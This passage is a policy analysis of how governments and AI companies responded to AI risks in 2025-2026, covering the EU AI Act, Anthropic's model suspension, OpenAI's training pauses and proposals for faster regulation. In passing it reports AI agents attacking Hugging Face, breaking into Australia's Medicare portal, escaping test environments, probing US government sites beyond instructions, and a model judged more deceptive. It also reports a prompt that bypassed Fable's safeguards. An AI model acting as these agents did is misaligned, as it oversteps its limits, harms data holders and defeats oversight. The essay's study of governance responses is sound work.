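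All these figures assume a 2 percent chance per year, but nobody knows the true chance for a new technology. The original alarm would be right 69 percent of the time if the chance were 20 percent a year, but less than 2 percent of the time if it were 0.2 percent. Two experts can therefore agree on how reliable a test is and still disagree about whether to act on the same worrying result.

### Whether only a disaster moves governments

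Early warnings may make little difference because governments ignore them. *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, published in March 2026 by the London think tank Chatham House, argues that rapid progress on global rules may be possible only after a crisis (Wilkinson, Krasodomski et al., 2026). Wilkinson and colleagues attribute the deadlock to the positions of the United States and China rather than to a lack of foresight. The United States sees no reason to restrict its own companies through a treaty, and China cannot accept inspections that would expose its models and training methods. Better summits would not change either position, but a crisis might, because it shortens deliberation, weakens vetoes and makes inaction worse for governments than cooperation.

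The Chernobyl nuclear accident in 1986 led countries to agree on international safety norms, although experts had long understood the risks. The financial crisis of 2007–08 led to a new international board to monitor financial stability and stricter rules for banks. After the WannaCry attack of 2017, in which malicious software locked computers around the world, governments strengthened their national cybersecurity agencies. The worldwide response to Covid-19, however, was disjointed.

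Wilkinson and colleagues advise preparing for a crisis because governments tend to respond to crises with existing mechanisms rather than invent new ones, as Chatham House puts it in the paper's recommendations. They propose ready-to-sign treaties with agreed limits on what AI may do, and national safety institutes with the authority to respond to emergencies. They also want tested procedures for shutting models down, and back-channels between rivals, similar to the Cold War telephone links. Governments would define in advance what triggers their crisis powers and keep those powers under democratic control.

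The examples show that a crisis can lead to new rules, but they don't show that a crisis is necessary. Wilkinson and colleagues started with famous disasters, so they could not find out how often governments act without one. Biologists paused work on recombinant DNA and mirror bacteria before any accident, and the United States banned most CFC spray cans seven years before anyone reported the ozone hole. Unlike those decisions, the Montreal Protocol needed rivals to agree, and it followed a shocking measurement rather than a catastrophe. Good monitoring may therefore partly substitute for a crisis, though CFCs were worth far less to governments than AI is today.

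Waiting for a crisis before acting on existential risks is dangerous because humanity may not recover from the first one. Suppose that a technology causes about one serious accident a year and that one in 20 of these is beyond recovery. If governments act only after the first accident, there is a 5 percent chance that it will already be too late to act. Otherwise they can begin to respond, but further accidents, each with the same risk, may happen before they finish.

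| Time from the first accident to an effective response | Chance of an unrecoverable accident by then |
|---|---|
| 30 months | 16 percent |
| 6 months | 7 percent |
| None | 5 percent |

Preparation of the kind Wilkinson and colleagues recommend could take the world from the first row to the second. That is a large improvement, but preparing for the aftermath cannot reduce the risk below 5 percent, because the remaining risk comes from the accident that everyone was waiting for as a warning. Reducing it further requires acting on an earlier, less convincing sign.

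The example also assumes that small accidents come before large ones. That is often true of reactors and aircraft, but it might not be true of an AI system that behaved well whenever it detected a test, or of a mirror bacterium that spread from a single leak. People can also draw the wrong lesson from an accident if they blame the company involved and overlook a flaw that its competitors share. The attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents was at least recoverable, so people have a chance to learn from it.

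### What would settle the question

The most useful measure would be the time between a warning and the harm. Researchers could list dangerous abilities, such as finding and exploiting software flaws unaided, and publish a trigger for each. They would then record when a system met the trigger, when its developer first noticed the ability and when someone first used it to do damage. If the intervals were usually longer than two or three years, existing institutions could respond in time, and any failure to act would reflect a lack of will. Intervals of about a year would be a reason to build faster institutions and agree on triggers in advance. If the intervals were only a few weeks, little would help except completing preparations before the warning or slowing the technology.

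Researchers can also measure how reliable warnings are. A laboratory could train 50 models to have a harmless but hidden skill, mix them with 50 ordinary models and ask outside evaluators to find the ones with the skill. If the evaluators caught 90 percent, the margin of error would be about 8 percentage points. The share of ordinary models they wrongly flagged would give the rate of false alarms. Forecasters could improve on Todd's exercise by registering predictions about dangerous abilities beforehand and having someone else choose the questions and score the answers.

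None of this would reveal the underlying 2 percent chance that a new technology is dangerous. Nor could anyone measure how much warning comes before an existential catastrophe, because either nobody would be left to record it or the survivors would have no use for the answer. People will have to judge from smaller dangers, which may come with more warning than the largest ones.

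## How governments and companies responded to AI in 2025 and 2026

A government may respond slowly because it lacks the legal power, staff or knowledge to go faster, or because it could go faster but prefers not to. Responses to AI in 2025 and 2026 took from a day to several years, sometimes in the same country and over the same kind of model, so comparing them gives some evidence of which reason applies.

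### The EU's AI Act

The European Union's AI Act is the slowest case. The European Commission proposed it in early 2021, about 18 months before ChatGPT appeared, with uses such as facial recognition in mind. Lawmakers adopted it in 2024. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that the Act's duties for "high-risk" systems, such as software that sorts job applications, will begin on 2 December 2027 for some systems and 2 August 2028 for others. If lawmakers do not postpone them again, the first of these duties will start more than six and a half years after the proposal.

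Some of the failure to act looks like inability. *AI: Governments Frozen in the AI Headlights* (Parekh, 2026) summarises a New York Times report of 27 September 2026, based on more than 20 interviews, about governments falling behind AI. The EU appointed the AI Act's 60-member scientific panel on advanced models only in June 2026, and the Commission's AI safety unit has about 40 people. The Act largely exempts research and testing before a product's release in Europe, so when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test, it was unclear whether the Act applied. Passing the Act faster would not have solved that problem, because the 2021 text was aimed at other dangers.

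The postponement is harder to blame on slow procedures. The Commission proposed it in November 2025 and it came into force on 27 July 2026, about eight months later, whereas the same institutions had taken three years to adopt the Act. Postponing a duty is simpler than defining it, however, and the Commission had a practical reason for the delay, since the technical standards companies needed to comply were not ready.

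European leaders also have reasons to hesitate beyond procedure. Commission President Ursula von der Leyen gathered senior officials on 4 September to discuss AI. According to Parekh, the commissioners have since been asking whether tougher rules would harm Europe economically and geopolitically if no one else followed, and they have reached no conclusion. France's President Macron had warned the year before that if all the leading companies are American or Chinese, Europe may have the best rules in the world and nothing to regulate.

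### Ninety-two days in Australia

Early on 19 June 2026, an OpenAI agent that had been asked to research medical spending broke into a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and retrieved non-public data. The agent was internal and lacked the usual safeguards of public models. OpenAI later said it had found no evidence that the agent saw patients' records. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) sets out in order the emails and text messages released to the Australian parliament in November. These messages make it possible to break the delay that followed the breach into parts.

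| Step | Completed in 2026 | Days taken |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI finds the breach in its records | 12 August at the latest | up to 54 |
| OpenAI notifies Services Australia, the agency responsible | 10 September | at least 29 |
| The news reaches the prime minister's office | 19 September | 9 |

The government also had some embarrassing delays. OpenAI sent its warning at 2.42 am to an address meant for tip-offs from the public, and nobody at Services Australia noticed it for almost 36 hours. After a weekend, staff confirmed the flaw on 15 September, and the prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute heard about it four days later. But even if the right people had read the email at once, the whole interval would still have been 83 days instead of 92.

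Most of the delay was in detection. OpenAI found the breach by going back over billions of test and training runs. In August it explained that its monitoring had concentrated on the work it considered riskiest and had not covered every run in which a model could use tools. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes the old system and its replacement. The four weeks after that discovery are harder to excuse, because OpenAI knew about the breach and needed only to send an email, though it may have spent part of that time checking what had happened.

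Prime Minister Anthony Albanese called the breach "fundamentally unacceptable" and complained about how long OpenAI had taken to reveal it (AP, 2026). His government set up a taskforce and a rapid review, and it now has a stronger case for the AI safety law it wants to introduce in 2027. A law requiring companies to report such breaches within days would address the four weeks OpenAI took to disclose this one, but not the previous 54 days, when the company had not yet noticed it.

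### Bills without a vote

In April 2026, on the day Anthropic warned that its new Mythos model was too dangerous to release, US Representatives Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte drafted a bill that would require safety tests for AI models. The bill had support from both parties, but according to Parekh's summary of the Times report, it had stalled five months later, along with dozens of others. Representative Ted Lieu proposed a compulsory "kill switch" after the attack on Hugging Face but could not interest enough colleagues. The chairman of the House committee responsible for AI legislation expected no vote on it until 2027.

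The bill was held up despite a warning and even a serious incident of the kind that Chatham House's researchers expected to break political deadlocks, and drafting it was evidently not the obstacle. The Times listed several obstacles that governments share, including national politics, weak technical knowledge, and fear of falling behind in a race that could shape economic and military power. Of these, only weak technical knowledge limits governments' ability to act, while the others are reasons for not wanting to act or for waiting until someone else has. Many smaller countries are waiting for the United States and China to set the tone.

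A British member of parliament told the Times that governments think in years rather than weeks or months, which suggests that they may be unable to respond quickly. That summer, however, the American government showed that it could also make decisions within days.

### Three days to withdraw a model

Anthropic released two versions of one model on 9 June 2026. Claude Fable 5, for the general public, had strong safeguards against misuse for hacking. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small group of trusted partners for defending computer systems. On 12 June the Commerce Department ordered the company, under export control law, to block access by all foreign nationals, even those inside the United States. Anthropic could not reliably tell which users were foreign nationals, so it switched off both models for everyone.

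The order followed a report by Amazon researchers, who had bypassed Fable's safeguards with a prompt that led it to identify software flaws. In one case the model also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw. Over the next 18 days Anthropic trained a classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, which now blocks the technique in more than 99 percent of cases. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) adds that government researchers tested both the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick lifted the controls on 30 June (Washington Examiner's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s advanced Mythos and Fable models*), and customers regained access the next day.

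Lutnick said the government had used those weeks to make sure that Fable was in "alignment" with American interests, according to Bove (2026). But the danger may have been small. When Anthropic repeated Amazon's experiment, several less capable models found the same flaws, including Kimi K2.7, a Chinese model that an American order could not withdraw. Every model Anthropic tried could also write the same code to exploit one of the flaws. Anthropic had a commercial interest in that result, but the government offered no evidence of its own in response. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), issued on the evening of the order, Anthropic complained that the letter had not explained the security concern in any detail.

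If Anthropic was right, the order was a false alarm. It took a product away from a very large number of users for 19 days, and the new classifier refuses harmless programming requests more often. But the order was reversible, and the government reversed it quickly. Suspending the product while experts checked it would also have been desirable if the model could have helped attackers cause a catastrophe.

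Critics objected to the method. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* accepted that governments may need to license the most dangerous models but called this decision "entirely arbitrary", because it was not based on a formal test or agreed threshold and came after the release. The administration had been feuding with Anthropic for months over military uses of its models, so outsiders could not tell whether it acted out of concern for safety or dislike of the company. The Brennan Center (2026), a legal policy institute, called the ban "chaotic". Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) warned that limits on American releases would help Chinese competitors. *Fable's Return and Fallout* doubted that governments should intervene in releases at all, but argued that if they do, companies need to know the standard in advance. Anthropic itself wanted the government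 to have the power to block unsafe models, under a law with clear and fair procedures.

The episode shows that the US government could act within days once it wanted to, but the order worked because Anthropic controlled access to both models and could turn them off. Nobody can do that with an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run, so the episode does not show that the government could act as fast against every model. Thorlin (2026) explains in *The Supreme Court's Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet* that the Supreme Court has also left the federal government only a narrow path to regulating open-weight models. Inability is therefore a serious possible explanation for government inaction on these models.

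### OpenAI's pauses

A company can stop its own work without asking anyone. When OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, the company immediately suspended use of its most advanced models in any research run that could execute code or reach the internet. It later paused part of the training of its newest models for two weeks. On 18 August its largest planned training run was still on hold.

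OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires stronger safeguards during development, not only before release, once a model reaches a "critical" level of ability. In hacking, a model reaches this level when it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets, given only a general goal. On 7 August, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out this level for a coming model, Astra. It slowed development, as the framework required (Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026)). The company announced the finding and the response together because it had decided long before how to respond.

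OpenAI estimated that monitoring, one of the new precautions, takes about 20 percent as much computing power as the work being monitored. When the system raises its most serious kind of alert, staff are expected to stop the activity unless they establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false, a kind of deadline few governments have ever given officials.

Within about a month of the slowdown, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra with a "critical" rating for hacking. On the weekend of 19 September, agents again escaped from a secure test environment, despite the improvements made since July (Kahn 2026, *OpenAI pauses training a second time*). On 25 September the company disclosed that it was also reviewing incidents in which its agents had gone beyond their instructions on US government websites. Hours later it halted training of its latest models, for the second time in three months. It said it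 would resume only once it was confident in additional safeguards, and that it expected to pause again in future (Condon 2026, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*).

On 28 September OpenAI confirmed that it would not release its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). The model had done worse than its predecessor on two tests, one of staying within the limits of a task and one of reporting what it had done (Kanchwala, 2026, *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*). OpenAI had planned to release it in October, and released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. Withholding GPT-6.1 Astra looks like the soundest of OpenAI's decisions, because the company based it on test results and made it before the public could use the model.

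OpenAI's first pause was quick, but it had not ended the response lag by late September, because agents had escaped again. The security specialist Matthew Rosenquist doubted that the lag would end soon. In *OpenAI Pauses Training Again Due to Escaped AI* (2026), he argued that AI companies are technically brilliant but lack experience in cybersecurity, a separate discipline. On this view, they cannot contain their models even if they want to.

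OpenAI's willingness to slow down is also open to question. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote in September that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer. But in the same essay he wrote that the best argument for training much smarter models quickly was the need to build defences. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, found this circular because it would mean using more powerful AI to defend against powerful AI. OpenAI's leaders can also reject the advice of its internal safety group, which lets them stop work quickly and resume it just as quickly when a rival gets ahead.

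In August, the company restricted its own model as soon as tests suggested a danger, but it took four weeks to send an email about a breach it had already documented in Australia. The same people, under the same pressure, acted faster when the decision concerned their own product than when it meant admitting a failure to someone else, though two decisions are too few to prove a pattern.

### A cryptography scare that ended in three days

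On 30 November 2026 Anthropic published four papers on lattice cryptography, a family of codes designed to withstand quantum computers. One described a new attack that an AI model had discovered. The attack posed no existential risk, but a serious flaw would have been alarming because banks and governments are adopting these codes. A panel called the Cryptography Incident Review Group quickly concluded that the attack does not break the official American standards. On 3 December NIST, the agency that sets them, said it had assessed the results and remained confident in the standards.

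NIST acted quickly largely because it had spent years choosing the standards, so it already had the experts, authority and knowledge it needed. Its decision to change nothing was also the easiest kind to make. The panel expects others to improve the attack, so the reassurance may not last.

### A voluntary framework with a threat behind it

Ten days before the order against Anthropic, President Trump had signed an executive order on advanced AI. It directed a group led by the National Security Agency to design a voluntary framework under which companies would give the government access to models for up to 30 days before release. The order stated that it created no compulsory licence. According to an article on the legal site Just Security, courts would have struck down such a licence because the order invoked no existing statute. The administration reportedly finished the framework in early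 August, two months after the order, and kept it secret.

The export controls made it risky for a company to refuse a government request. On 26 June OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request, and on 8 July Axios reported that the administration had approved a general release. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* calls the framework "voluntary" in name only. The think tank often criticizes the president, but its main objection would apply to any administration. Without published rules, a president could secretly give one political party early access to a powerful model before an election and deny it to the other.

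Other critics disagreed about what was wrong. Olaizola Rosenblat (2026), in *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, considered the order a sound basis for regulation but thought it should have been mandatory. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank, saw no need for new powers. The Commerce Department's testing centre, CAISI, had examined models from Anthropic and OpenAI under voluntary arrangements since 2024, and the institute expected any new form of control to be used as a political weapon. De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, criticised the secrecy. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, pointed out that in October it was still unclear which models the framework covered.

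This case fits neither explanation neatly. The administration wanted control over releases and got it within weeks. It had no legal power to demand that control openly, and it relied on pressure instead of asking Congress for the power. The lack of authority did not prevent a fast response, but it made the response less accountable.

Trump's public statements were similarly uneven. In September 2026 he called fears about AI a "hoax" and said the United States would not be "putting on brakes", but that same week he agreed with President Xi Jinping to share information about AI dangers. In October he announced a task force on superintelligence. In early November, according to Reuters, he said he did not mind guardrails as long as they did not leave the country far behind China. On 19 November, Bloomberg reported, he told foreign leaders that his government opposed "any form of robust regulation".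 His tone had softened, but he still opposed the kind of law that was pending in Congress.

Britain's minister for AI, Kanishka Narayan, took the warnings more seriously but stopped well short of a crackdown. Asked in late September about a former Anthropic employee's claim that AI could kill everyone, he told Fortune that countries must "harden and build your defenses" and that testing was "good but clearly insufficient". But he was mainly worried about cyberattacks and about help with biological and chemical weapons. Ahmed (2026) reported in *U.K.'s AI lead calls for countries to ‘harden and build defenses’* that Narayan thought it took a long chain of reasoning to get from those risks to an existential threat.

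Narayan's answer suggests a third explanation for weak responses. A minister who is able and willing to act may still do little about human extinction because he doubts that it is a real prospect. Stronger defences against hackers and pathogens would be useful either way, and Britain can build them without anyone's agreement. Narayan also hopes to use Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies to agree on principles for AI, but that will be harder because the White House has reportedly urged members to take a hands-off approach to it.

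### What the fast responses had in common

| Response | Time taken | Who had to agree | Authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI slows work on Astra | Announced with the test result | The company's leaders | Control of its own research |
| US order against two Anthropic models | 3 days after release | Commerce Department | Existing export control law |
| NIST statement on lattice cryptography | 3 days | One agency | Existing responsibility for the standards |
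| OpenAI's second pause | About a week after the escape | The company's leaders | Control of its own research |
| US framework for early access | 2 months from order to text | The president and his agencies | None needed while voluntary |
| US bill on safety tests | No vote after 5 months | Both houses of Congress and the president | A new law |
| EU high-risk duties | More than 6 years | European Parliament and member governments | A new law |

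In every response that took a week or less, one organisation could decide alone under powers it already had, as in the fastest historical cases. But the responses in the table involved different tasks. The fast decisions all either stopped something or issued a statement, and stopping one model is far simpler than writing rules for thousands of companies. Nobody has shown that a government can or should regulate a whole industry in three days.

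Having a reviewer in place helped less consistently, because reviewers save time only if someone tells them about the problem and waits for their answer. CAISI had been testing Anthropic's models for nearly two years, but according to Transformer the June order was not based on a formal testing process, so the centre's experience helped mainly in lifting the order. Australia's AI Safety Institute learned of the Medicare breach nine days after the first email.

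The better fast decisions drew on earlier work. OpenAI had written down its threshold for hacking before GPT-6.1 Astra came near it, and had an older model to compare Astra with. NIST knew its own standards thoroughly. The Commerce Department had no published threshold, and much of the assessment seems to have happened after it acted. That was tolerable mainly because officials could undo the measure, which they did in 18 days.

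### Telling inability from unwillingness

Both explanations predict long delays, so researchers cannot use the length of a delay to choose between them. What people did during the delay is more useful evidence. Suppose that in the five months after April, a congressional committee sent 30 newer bills on other subjects to a vote and none of the bills on AI. The committee would have had time for the AI bills and chosen to use it on something else. If it had dealt with almost nothing, the queue would explain the delay. Researchers could count the bills from public records, and they could divide other delays into working days and idle days, as the Australian documents allow.

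They would have to check whether an inability to act was someone's choice. The Commission's safety unit may be too small to keep up, but European governments decide how much to spend on it. A shortage of staff in a single year looks like a limit on what Europe can do, but if the unit still has 40 people in 2028, after several more incidents, it will look as if governments chose to keep it small.

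The clearest evidence on whether unwillingness or procedure is the main obstacle to AI legislation would come from lawmakers becoming more willing while the procedures stay the same. The Congress that meets in January 2027 will work under much the same rules as the last one. If its leaders come to favour compulsory testing and pass a bill within weeks, as their predecessors did with the Patriot Act, unwillingness was the main obstacle. If a clear majority wants the bill and it still takes two years, the main obstacle is procedure. Australia offers a similar test, because its government already says it wants a law. The time from the first draft until companies have to comply will show how fast a willing government can act.

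If the technical standards are ready by 2 December 2027, European lawmakers will have lost their best excuse for postponing the duties again.

To test whether officials are slow to act simply because they doubt the danger, researchers could privately ask ministers and senior civil servants how likely they think an AI catastrophe is, then compare the answers with what each of them did over the following year. If those who said 10 percent did no more than those who said one in a million, better evidence about the risk would probably not make officials act sooner.

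## Whether governments can be made to decide faster

In March 2024 the US Environmental Protection Agency lowered the limit for fine particles in the air. Changing this one number took three years (Caputo 2026, *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement*). The agency had itself chosen to revisit the limit, so reluctance explains little of the delay. It had to process 700,000 public comments, and it published a 200-page explanation where the law requires a "concise general statement".

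Nicholas Caputo, a law professor at Johns Hopkins University, blames slow government decisions on procedures that have piled up since the 1880s. Companies send agencies detailed objections partly to prepare for lawsuits, and agencies write long replies with judges in mind. Each requirement is reasonable on its own, but reformers struggle to remove it because someone has learned to profit from it. An essay for the Niskanen Center, a Washington think tank, makes a similar complaint about environmental reviews, court challenges and the rules for hiring and purchasing.

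### Changing the procedures

A legislature can make later decisions faster by letting an expert body update a rule without a new law, much as the Montreal Protocol let governments tighten its limits without a new treaty. But the body needs clear legal power. Congress created the Interstate Commerce Commission in 1887 to control the railways, but in 1897 the Supreme Court ruled that Congress had never explicitly given it the power to set rates. After that, the commission did little more than collect data until Congress granted it that power in 1906.

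American courts have recently made delegation harder again. Since 2024, judges have not had to accept an agency's reading of an ambiguous law. The Supreme Court also expects Congress to authorize an agency clearly before the agency decides questions of great economic or political importance. In June 2026 it ruled that Congress cannot protect the heads of most independent agencies from dismissal by the president. An agency that wrote AI rules under a vaguely worded law would risk a lawsuit.

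Expedited rulemaking shortens the implementing stage. American agencies may skip public comment if they have "good cause", such as an emergency, but a court can later cancel the rule if it finds they lacked good cause.

Expiry dates work less directly. Legislators may agree sooner, while the evidence is still weak, to a measure that ends after two years unless they renew it. This also partly addresses the objection to acting in haste, since a mistaken rule lapses if nobody defends it. But renewal can become routine. Congress set an expiry date of 2005 for several surveillance powers in the Patriot Act and then made most of them permanent. A deadlocked legislature can also let a useful rule lapse.

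Karen Kornbluh, a former US ambassador to the OECD, combined several such ideas in *Democracy needs a faster way to control AI* (30 November 2026). She argued that the old method of passing vague laws for independent agencies to interpret was slow and prone to industry influence even before the Supreme Court weakened it. She wants Congress to write companies' main duties into law, including reporting safety incidents and keeping a working off switch. Developers would have to prove that a model is safe, and independent testers would check the proof.

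Under a plan by Senator Mark Kelly, government scientists and security agencies would have six months to define hazard levels for AI and the safeguards each level requires, much as health officials do for biological laboratories. Kornbluh would add default rules that take effect if an agency misses its deadline. Congress did this for hazardous waste in 1984, when it banned companies from burying any waste for which the Environmental Protection Agency had not set a treatment standard in time. The ban gave companies that might otherwise have delayed the standards a reason to want them finished.

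| Measure | Stage it shortens | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Power to update rules | Deciding, after the first law | Courts may rule that the legislature never granted it |
| Skipping public comment | Implementing | Officials miss mistakes that outsiders would have caught |
| Expiry dates | Deciding | Renewal becomes routine, or a useful rule lapses |
| Compulsory incident reports | Detecting | Companies cannot report what they have not noticed |
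| Deadlines with default rules | Implementing | The default may be crude |
| Lawsuits by citizens and states | Taking effect, if the agency neglects enforcement | Courts are slow |

In the 30-month example, suppose that incident reports cut detection from 6 months to 3, and that deadlines cut the time for a decision to be implemented and take effect from 9 months to 6. The response would then take 24 months and arrive exactly on time. If the danger also fitted a hazard level that experts had already defined, most of the 9 months spent deciding would disappear, and the response could come up to 9 months early.

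Congress has to pass the law first, and the bills that Kornbluh cites were still proposals when she wrote. Detailed duties are also harder to update than vague ones, which is a problem if developers find a new way to improve their models. Kelly's plan partly avoids this by leaving the hazard levels to experts. But the experts would need staff, and by Kornbluh's figures, the government's AI testing centre has about $10 million a year, while the Food and Drug Administration spends $2.1 billion overseeing drugs. If an agency cannot do the work by the six-month deadline, the default rule will take effect.

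### What AI could speed up

AI tools might shorten some of the same stages without any change in the law. The research organisation Forethought has argued for developing such tools early. *AI Tools for Existential Security* (Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt, 2025; summarised in Forethought's *Our research*) divides them into tools that improve human judgement, tools that help groups find and pursue shared goals, and tools for dealing with specific dangers.

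Forecasting systems could help with detection by scanning for early signs of danger, as Sentinel's software already does with news. During assessment, a language model could read thousands of studies and list the assumptions their conclusions depend on. Drafting tools could write a rule and check it for conflicts with existing law. Negotiators could use AI to search for terms that every side prefers to no agreement, which might shorten the deciding stage.

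Vaintrob (2025), in *The AI Adoption Gap*, warned that the US government was falling behind private companies in using AI and might become unable to handle the dangers that AI creates. Slow adoption now could also lead to reckless adoption later, because after a crisis agencies would face pressure to automate quickly, with less time for testing and less power to bargain with the few companies selling the best systems. Vaintrob therefore recommended simpler purchasing, better data systems, more technical staff and outside experts on standby. A commenter on the paper's LessWrong copy objected that tools prepared outside government would still have to go through approvals, purchasing and staff training during the crisis, which might take as long as building them inside.

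### Two years to sign a contract

Purchasing is one of the best-documented obstacles to faster decisions. *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026), a report by Congress's audit agency, the Government Accountability Office, examined 13 AI purchases at four agencies. Leaders at the Department of Veterans Affairs said that an ordinary contract can take two years to award, partly because approval can take up to a year, and that agencies buying at this pace are no longer getting innovation.

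Agencies can buy faster, but they may lose the ability to check what they have bought. The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) wanted AI to help communities plan for natural disasters. It could not meet its deadlines with a new contract, so it used an existing one that did not let it require further testing by the vendor. The managers of Maven, a military system that finds possible targets in images, wanted results quickly, so they began without clear written requirements and then found that they could not hold vendors to weekly deliveries.

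The other barriers are harder to separate from one another:

- **Skills.** Officials at all the agencies GAO interviewed lacked access to enough data scientists and engineers, who are needed both to choose a system and to judge its work.
- **Secrecy.** Vaintrob noted that sensitive data and security approvals make AI harder for governments to adopt. The agency that runs federal purchasing gave up on one popular programming assistant because its maker was not planning to seek the required authorisation.
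- **Trust.** Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) found that low public trust slows adoption, as does a culture in which officials avoid risk.

Government budgeting is slow, since planning starts a year and a half before the money is available. GAO found in June 2026 that federal purchasing rules still did not define cloud computing, through which most agencies would use AI. *AI in government* (Lewis, 2026) argues that the main barrier is the structure and habits of government, not a lack of interest in the tools among agencies.

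Agencies nevertheless reported more than 3,600 uses of AI in 2025, five times as many as in 2023, although Brookings calculated that nearly 60 percent of those with a known status were still pilots or at an earlier stage. Gallup found that federal and state employees had rapidly taken up AI over two years and closed much of the supposed gap with the private sector, but still trailed its leading industries. Vaintrob's warning may therefore already be out of date for individual workers. It is more persuasive for the systems that whole agencies depend on, because employees can learn to use a chatbot without anyone redesigning how the agency makes decisions.

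### Why ten times faster becomes twice as fast

Suppose that governments overcome all these barriers. The computer designer Gene Amdahl explained in 1967 why speeding up part of a job helps less than people expect. If AI affects a share *p* of the original time and makes that part *s* times faster, then

overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*)

If a government process takes 24 months and AI does 60 percent of it ten times faster, that 60 percent shrinks from 14.4 months to about 1.4, but the other 9.6 months remain. The whole process would then take about 11 months, making it only about 2.2 times faster. Even if AI did its part instantly, the process would still take 9.6 months.

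| Share of the process that AI affects | Total if AI is ten times faster | Total if AI is instant |
|---|---|---|
| 30 percent | 17.5 months | 16.8 months |
| 60 percent | 11.0 months | 9.6 months |
| 90 percent | 4.6 months | 2.4 months |

A faster model therefore saves less time than using AI in more of the steps. In the middle row, going from ten times faster to instant saves 1.4 months, while extending AI from 60 to 90 percent of the process saves 6.5 months. This difference will tempt governments in a hurry to automate the steps they had reserved for people.

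If AI did 60 percent of the 30-month response ten times faster, the response would take 13.8 months and arrive about 10 months early. But if the technology also moved twice as fast, leaving 12 months instead of 24, the response would be almost 2 months late. Even if AI did its share instantly, the remaining steps would take 12 months, and the response would arrive just on time. Asymmetric acceleration would therefore still be a problem for governments with excellent software, because those remaining steps happen at human speed.

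People can also easily overestimate how much of a process AI can affect. Fifty people spending a minute on each of the 700,000 comments could read them all in about six weeks, so having AI read them would probably have saved only a small part of the three years. Most of the potential saving is in work that has to happen in sequence, such as preparing an analysis, getting other departments to approve it and revising it afterwards.

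### Which delays are worth keeping

AI cannot easily shorten the time needed for elections, public consultation, negotiation, court cases and building trust. That time includes safeguards against bad decisions as well as simple waiting.

Consultation seems worth the time it takes. In *A Busier Government, Not a Better One*, Broughel (2026) cites a GAO survey of 52 government offices, almost all of which said comments had led to substantive changes in their final rules. The public usually has a month or two to comment, so abolishing that period would shorten a three-year process only slightly, and officials would lose a chance to discover their mistakes. But the benefits are uneven. Caputo points out that a construction company able to sue has a say in the process, while children with asthma do not.

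Court cases can last years, but governments can often keep judicial review without the delay by letting a rule apply while judges consider it. This suits measures that officials can undo, such as suspending a model, and is more dangerous for those they cannot. A company subject to an order like the one against Anthropic in June 2026 needs some way to challenge it, particularly when no published standard exists. Elections limit how long a bad government can stay in power, and they rarely need to delay an emergency response because governments can act between them.

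Negotiating and building trust are the hardest steps to speed up, even if AI drafts the treaty. Each government still has to persuade its own supporters, and if trust depends on two years of clean inspections, AI cannot shorten that period.

Idle time is a better target, because leaving a contract in a queue for months protects nobody unless someone is examining it. The same is true of the nine days it took for news of the Medicare breach to reach the Australian prime minister's office. Governments could remove much of this waiting by giving officials deadlines and clear responsibility, and few of those changes need AI.

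### Caputo and Broughel

Caputo hopes that AI will make government easier to oversee as well as faster. In his account, governments need experts to handle complex technology, but courts, legislators and voters cannot easily understand what the experts do. Societies responded by requiring more records and procedures, which made government slower and, eventually, harder to understand. AI might break this pattern by explaining technical material and exposing the assumptions behind a decision, so overseers could check the reasoning instead of confirming that the paperwork exists.

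Caputo also proposes three legal changes. Agencies would keep a file on each AI system they use, recording its purpose, tests and versions. They would have to go through a new public process whenever an update to a system effectively changed a rule. Judges would give more weight to agencies that had audited their systems to a set standard. Caputo expects one audit to serve many decisions, which would save time. But the rule on updates could slow agencies down, because companies replace their models every few months and agencies might have to repeat the process each time.

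James Broughel, an economist who studies regulation, replied in August 2026 to an earlier essay by Caputo in the magazine *Pax Machina*. He argued that Caputo had explained how AI could help agencies produce more but had not asked what agencies want to produce. In his view, officials often make a decision outside the formal process and then use that process to justify it. With better tools and the same incentives, they would write better-looking justifications for the same decisions. Caputo, summarising the criticism, calls this possibility "scrutability theater".

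Broughel also expects AI to damage the information that agencies receive. Writing an expert comment used to take a lot of work, so a good one suggested its author had knowledge and something at stake. Once anyone can produce one with little effort, officials may start ignoring all of them, and people with real knowledge may stop writing. Even before generative AI, New York's attorney general found that nearly 18 million of the 22 million comments on a 2017 proposal about internet regulation were fake. In the 24-month example, if AI read comments and analyses ten times faster but people sent ten times as many, the process would still take 24 months.

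In a reply printed with the essay, Caputo agreed that agencies need the right incentives and that legal reform is probably necessary. But he thought that Congress, courts and the public could use AI too, to scrutinize agencies' decisions, and that officials who expect this would have a reason to decide better. This is plausible for a court that wants to know whether the evidence supports a rule, but less convincing for a legislator who has already made up his mind, since he can use AI to find arguments for the answer he wants.

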